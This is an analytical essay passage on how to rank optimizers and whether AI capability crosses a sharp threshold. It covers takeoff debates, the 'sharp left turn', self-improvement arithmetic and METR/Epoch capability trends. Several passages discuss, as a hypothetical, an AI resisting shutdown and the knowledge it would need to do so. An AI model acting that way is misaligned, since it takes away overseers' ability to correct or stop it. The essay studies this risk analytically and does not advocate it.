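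Other rankings depend on what a system's world model covers. *Advanced agent properties*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes *big-picture strategic awareness*. A system has this awareness if its world model includes, for example, the facts that it runs on a computer, would stop if someone switched the computer off, and is connected to other computers through the internet. Arbital calls this an absolute threshold because it doesn't depend on human performance, unlike the levels on Yudkowsky's scale.

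The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2020 that goal-directed agency involves six traits, each a matter of degree. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about large or far-off effects, works as a unified whole, and adapts its plans when circumstances change. A system can be strong in one trait and weak in another. For instance, a model trained only on impersonal data might understand physics extremely well but have no representation of itself.

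The biologist Michael Levin uses a single measure, the *cognitive light cone*, the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A thermostat's cone covers one room at the present moment, and a chess engine's covers one board until the end of the game. The cone of the wasp with several nests is larger, covering a patch of ground over several days. Her young develop into adults after she has left for good, so we could extend her cone to the next generation, unless we attribute the goal of producing adults to natural selection rather than to her. To apply Levin's measure, we therefore first have to decide which goals are the system's own.

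### Four systems on three scales

The table places the same systems on each kind of ranking. The last row describes an agent that is built around a large language model and can use tools and check its own work.

| System | How it chooses | Compared with people | What it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | feedback without prediction or learning | no better than a person with a thermometer, and fully predictable | nothing beyond the present temperature |
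| Digger wasp | feedback and memory, with no good evidence of internal testing | predictable in some tests and surprising in others | the state of its nests |
| Chess engine | internal testing, usually with no learning during play | superhuman at chess and useless elsewhere | the game, many moves ahead |
| Current AI agent | learned responses, with some internal or written testing of plans | superhuman at some tasks, with mistakes that people can still spot | much of the world, including facts about itself |

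Some of these placements need qualifying. The chess engine easily meets the conditions for a simulator within its game, but programmers usually write the rules into it, and Chu and colleagues focus mainly on models that a system learns. The AI agent could reach level 3 if it saved lessons from its failures and tested them before reusing them, so its level depends partly on the software around the language model.

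The engine ranks above the wasp if they are ranked by method or by performance against people, but below it if they are ranked by the extent of their goals. The AI agent models far more than the engine does, but the engine is still better for finding the best move in a difficult position. Watching the agent is a better way to predict what it will probably do next than looking at any of its ranks.

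### A ladder or a partial order

One way to combine several rankings is to place one system above another only if the first is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. This gives a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked, such as the wasp and the engine.

The more scales we use, the fewer pairs we can rank. Suppose Ngo's six traits varied independently across systems, with no ties. Each of two randomly chosen systems would have a 1 in 64 chance of being higher on all six, so we could rank only one pair in 32. If we also required the higher-ranked system to be at least as good at every task, we couldn't rank even a thermostat below a chess engine, because a chess engine can't heat a room.

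Cognitive abilities tend to occur together in animals because of how animals evolved. In Godfrey-Smith's survey, the animals that learn from reward also learn which events go together, so these two abilities can be ranked in order. People also combine language, planning and a broad understanding of the world, so it's natural to picture them at the top of a single scale. Engineers can separate these abilities, as they did with Deep Blue, which could plan chess moves but had neither of the other two.

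We can always force systems into a single ranking by weighting each scale and adding up the scores, as Legg and Hutter do for tasks. But a small change in the weights could then reverse the order of the wasp and the engine.

We can answer many practical questions without an overall rank. Arbital gives the example of an AI that might resist being switched off. This problem arises when the AI knows that it has an off switch and that being switched off would make it less likely to achieve its goals, and also chooses actions for their consequences across many domains. A chess engine that no person can beat has neither property, and an AI could have both while playing chess badly.

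## Whether a threshold separates weak from strong optimizers

Ranking systems from weakest to strongest doesn't establish whether there is a gap between weak and strong optimizers. Some AI researchers believe there is a threshold. They expect any system above it to be able to master any subject and to be very hard to control, and any system below it to remain a tool. Others expect optimizers to get stronger gradually, with no such threshold.

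The two sides sometimes argue about different things, because a threshold can lie in a system's mechanism, in its measured ability or in its consequences. A threshold in mechanism is a change in how the system works, such as when a network first compares plans. A threshold in measured ability is a sudden rise in a test score. A threshold in consequences is a point where a small gain in ability makes a large difference to the world, much as a steadily rising river may do no damage until it reaches the top of its banks.

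### Reliability over long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
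| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On the 100-step task, the system seems to go from useless to dependable, although it works the same way as before and only makes mistakes less often. On the 10-step task, the same improvement looks much less dramatic. A jump in measured ability therefore doesn't imply a jump in how the system works, and whether a jump appears at all depends partly on the length of the task.

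A modest change in mechanism can also have a huge effect on the score. If a system that gets 90% of steps right learns to check its work and catches nine out of ten mistakes, it will get 99% right, and its success rate on the 100-step task will rise almost 14,000-fold.

Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that AI agents fail in roughly this way, with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. But some of the data don't fit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every run, it would have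 had mixed results on 97% of the tasks. The model seems to have often lacked a skill that a task required, with random slips explaining only some of its failures.

### Four candidate lines

One candidate is the line between goals about the next step and longer goals. Low regret on longer goals guarantees that an agent has some information about each transition, while success at the next step alone doesn't. Just past that line, however, the guarantee can be too loose to exclude any estimate. For a transition that happens half the time, the formula allows even a perfect agent's estimate to be off by 0.71 at depth 2, although no estimate of an even chance can be off by more than 0.5. The formula first excludes some estimates at depth 4, and the allowed error then shrinks gradually. The line would also count too many systems as strong optimizers, since a commuter acting from habit and a wasp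 stocking her nest both complete long sequences of steps.

Another candidate is a system's understanding that it is part of the world. A system can have some of this knowledge without the rest, though Arbital treats it as an absolute threshold. In *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), Laine, Chughtai and colleagues asked 16 language models more than 13,000 questions to test, for instance, whether they could predict their own behavior or tell a test from real use. All the models did better than chance, but even the best fell far short of people on some of the tasks.

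Gradual learning can still change behavior suddenly. To resist being switched off, for example, an AI needs to know several things, including how to prevent the shutdown. If it learns these over several months, its behavior may not change until it learns the last one.

The ability to improve one's own optimizing is the best candidate for a threshold in an optimizer's effects. In a loose sense, this ability is common. People learn how to study better, and natural selection produced sexual reproduction, which changed how selection works. The effects depend on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit, and each one makes possible another *k* times as large. The table shows the total gain.

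| *k* | After 3 improvements | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 16 | about 138,000 |

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. While the stack was small, each neutron led to less than one further neutron on average, so the reaction died out. The last layers raised the average to about 1.0006, and the reaction grew until the team stopped it.

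The line at *k* = 1 is sharp, but the reactor worked by the same physics on both sides of it. Crossing the line is hard to notice in time because the three rows of the table are almost the same at first. *k* also depends on both the system and its circumstances, and it falls if the remaining improvements are harder to find or if an AI has to wait for experiments and new chips.

Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". Much of the reasoning is in his *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022). We mostly define new concepts in terms of concepts we already have, so a mind needs some to start with. If the starting set is *functionally complete*, the mind can combine those concepts to define any mathematical object, and can therefore model any environment.

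Logic gates, which Ruthenis mentions as one possible starting set, show that such a threshold can be sharp. An AND gate is on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate is on when at least one is. However many of these we connect, turning an input on can never turn the output off, so we can't use them to build an alarm that sounds when a signal stops. If we add a gate that reverses its input, we can build any logic circuit.

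But Ruthenis also explains why a complete set isn't enough. No mind with limited working memory can handle a concept made of millions of logic gates, so it has to bundle familiar combinations into new units and ignore what is inside them. How well it does this is a matter of degree, as are the other variables he lists, such as memory, the quality of the starting concepts and the weight a system gives to planning over habit. Computers also differ by degree, even when they can run the same programs. With enough memory, ENIAC, completed in 1945, could in principle have run any program a phone can, but it did about 5,000 additions a second and a phone does billions.

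His account of how agency might develop is also gradual, though he expects its details to be wrong. A program starts by playing platform games with fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it learns to test the height and adjust. If jumping sometimes also fires a weapon, and there are too many such combinations to memorize, the program needs a standard of success by which to retrain itself as it plays. Later it learns to retrain itself in its imagination, where a mistake can't kill it, and finally to plan. These are real changes in mechanism, but each starts out weak and gains influence slowly.

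*general intelligence is not that definite* calls the all-or-nothing view confused and prefers to speak loosely of a scale, though it admits that a scale has limitations too. It points out that thinking things keep looking for new ways to think, which would mean that a mind's set of methods is never complete. A reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* asked whether any humans have the supposed all-or-nothing property and, if so, why an AI that acquired it wouldn't be like them. This is a good question, because a line that every healthy adult has crossed can't by itself explain why an AI above it would be far more powerful than people. There may well be a threshold in what a mind can represent in principle, but we can infer little from it about how strongly the mind can steer.

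### The case for a sharp change

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in late 2008, on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, whether AI would suddenly become far more powerful. The case for a sharp change, as Yudkowsky and others have developed it since, rests on roughly five premises:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have walked on the Moon.
2. The difference comes from the greater general ability of each human mind.
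3. AI can gain ability even faster, because one insight can make many problems easier and a system can improve itself.
4. New abilities tend to appear suddenly as AI systems grow.
5. Once a system's abilities carry over to new fields, they will do so much better than its good behavior does.

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two lines separated some six or seven million years ago, which isn't long for evolution. Yudkowsky concluded from this that a modest number of design changes had produced an effectively discontinuous result.

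Hanson thought that culture explained most of it. Once our ancestors could copy one another well enough, their discoveries accumulated, and no individual had to be clever enough to make them all. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) found some support for this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. This doesn't settle the matter, because children later far outgrow chimpanzees in physical reasoning too, though by then they have had years of teaching.

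Even if Hanson is right, there may have been a threshold in consequences. Suppose each generation adds ten useful ideas and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. If it passes on 90%, the stock levels off at 100 ideas. If it passes on 99%, the stock levels off at 1,000, and if nothing gets lost, it grows forever. A small improvement in passing on knowledge could have transformed human life. Language models can't go through this transition in the same way, because they start by learning from text that human culture has already produced.

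The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their failure at both is weak evidence about what a mind slightly less capable than a human's could do if someone were trying to make it useful. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful, so they should see partial successes along the way.

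The 2008 debate centered on the premise about insight and self-improvement. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which different organizations make and then copy or trade. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and he thought another such shift could shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. But he doubted that a single team could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

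Both men later discussed AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how fast a simple method can pass human level. Hanson answered that a leap in one board game is weak evidence about the whole range of human tasks. Hanson seems right about this, although language models have since shown that a single method can work across a very wide range of tasks.

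Christiano argues that people will already be using an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be far faster than any growth in history, so continuous progress could feel abrupt.

One objection is that the last part of the work people still do might limit the speed of research. Suppose machines do their part of a project instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed. If people do 10% of the work, the project goes 10 times faster than before, and if they do 1%, it goes 100 times faster. Once people do none of it, their speed no longer limits the project. Christiano replies that a laboratory in this position would already have given the remaining work to a machine that did it less well, so people would be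 improving the results only slightly by the time they left.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave evidence for sudden abilities by listing tasks where small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to harsh scoring. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like success on the 100-step task. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests involved two scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

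Scoring doesn't explain every apparent threshold, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text. On some tests, even when the score gave partial credit, models performed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they improved.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) documents a real change in mechanism. During a short period early in training, networks form a circuit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it there. At about the same time, they abruptly become better at using information from earlier in a text. But networks with only two layers cross this threshold, so it can't separate weak from strong optimizers. Changes in mechanism may be common,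 and most may be minor.

The final premise comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that an AI will eventually generalize well enough to master subjects as different as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he calls this event a *sharp left turn*. Its abilities would hold up in new fields because failed predictions and plans would expose its mistakes, but nothing would correct its goals in the same way. He cites human evolution as a precedent because it selected for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

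This difference between abilities and goals is plausible, and it could cause trouble even if abilities grew slowly. Human evolution is weaker evidence for a sudden change. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), points out that evolution could pass on genes but almost nothing of what an animal learned in its lifetime. Human abilities took off when culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training has no comparable limit, because developers directly adjust the network that does the learning. The argument is convincing for training so far, though agents that learned on the job and shared every lesson with their copies might introduce a new way of passing on learning, as culture did.

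### Whether selection favors the smartest system

Ruthenis expects that once a network can plan, planning will gradually take over from its fixed reactions. Planning works better in new situations, and a system that plans keeps steering itself into new situations. But planning takes time and energy, and in a stable environment a fixed reaction that uses less of both may work just as well. In the match game, the remainder rule is better than a full search on every measure except flexibility.

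Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) measured this trade-off in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* by breeding some lines of fish for larger brains and others for smaller ones. Females with larger brains did better on a test of numerical learning, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, large-brained females survived better alongside predators, so whether a larger brain was a net advantage depended on the environment.

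In the most extreme version of this argument, simple machines that copy themselves and are just intelligent enough to spread could end up using most of the energy in the universe. The usual reply is that intelligence uses energy but also helps find more of it. Humans think more than any other animal and control a very large share of the Earth's resources. A group with both simple replicators and clever planners might also defeat one that had only replicators. This reply works as long as there are new resources to discover. If they run out, selection would not favor more intelligence than the competition requires, and a weaker optimizer that copies itself faster could displace a stronger one.

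### How AI ability has grown

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in expert time, at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. The first five figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

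| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is roughly a threefold increase each year. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year, which matches the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for November. Growth has sped up, but no model is far above the trend.

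A sudden jump could still go undetected because the estimates are so uncertain. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. The top is 13 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year's progress even at the faster rate.

Smooth growth can also surprise experts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes its author's January 2026 forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were close to 40.

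*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November 2026. Some of them involve judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, for example, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If general problem-solving arrived all at once, we would expect ability to rise together on tasks that require judgment and on verifiable ones.

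Agents' performance is similarly uneven in records of real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

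If the risk of failure per hour is constant throughout a task, both pairs of figures imply that this risk almost halved in seven months. The horizon would then double about every seven and a half months, half as fast as on METR's tests. This estimate is rough, because a constant risk would also imply about 21% success on the longer tasks in October instead of 35%. Still, it supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate both what AI can do in messy real work and how fast it is improving.

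Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so a jump on any single test has less effect. In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index and found another speedup, with the scores of Anthropic's models growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's use of computing power for training didn't speed up enough to explain this.

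Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the trend line for Anthropic's models as becoming about twice as steep, which is faster progress rather than a sudden jump in capability. That reading depends on which models the data includes. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could show only a single step up, at Claude Mythos, but including unreleased models makes the same period look like steady acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses put the new rate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that the figure for all developers together is 1.4.

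This evidence is most relevant to self-improvement. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is now twice as fast, half of it comes from the acceleration, so AI contributes about 40% of current progress. AI is therefore already helping to improve AI, though people are still in charge of the research. We can't tell from this whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one, because the totals look alike at first whether *k* is just below or just above 1. The public can't check the 80% figure, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

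A system can rank high on the index and still fail at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a later model does, employers may see a sudden change even though the index has risen only slightly.

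Mathematics provides the best evidence of a jump. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 long-standing problems, all from a single unreleased model. The problems came from fields including algebra, geometry, probability and logic, and many had stumped experts for decades, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours.

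Steadily rising ability could produce such a burst. A problem counts as either open or resolved, so partial progress doesn't change the count, and mathematicians have already solved the problems that people find easy. An AI could therefore improve for years without resolving any open problem, until it passed the level of the best mathematicians. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, and an AI's ability starts three standard deviations below the average difficulty and rises by one standard deviation every six months. The AI would solve about 2 problems in the first six months, 14 in the next six and 34 in the six after that.

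The timing also depends on when companies decide to try. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the solutions came within weeks. The release covered 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems, and each solution took an average of only three hours of computing, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. If OpenAI had worked through its list over several years, the same ability would have looked like a gradual rise.

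The consequences for mathematicians are still abrupt. To find out whether the mechanism also changed suddenly, researchers could give the same 4,000 problems to a series of earlier models and check whether each made more partial progress than the last. They would also need to know where the new model failed and how it reasoned. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems were too hard for the model and has published the agents' reasoning for only ten of the problems they solved.
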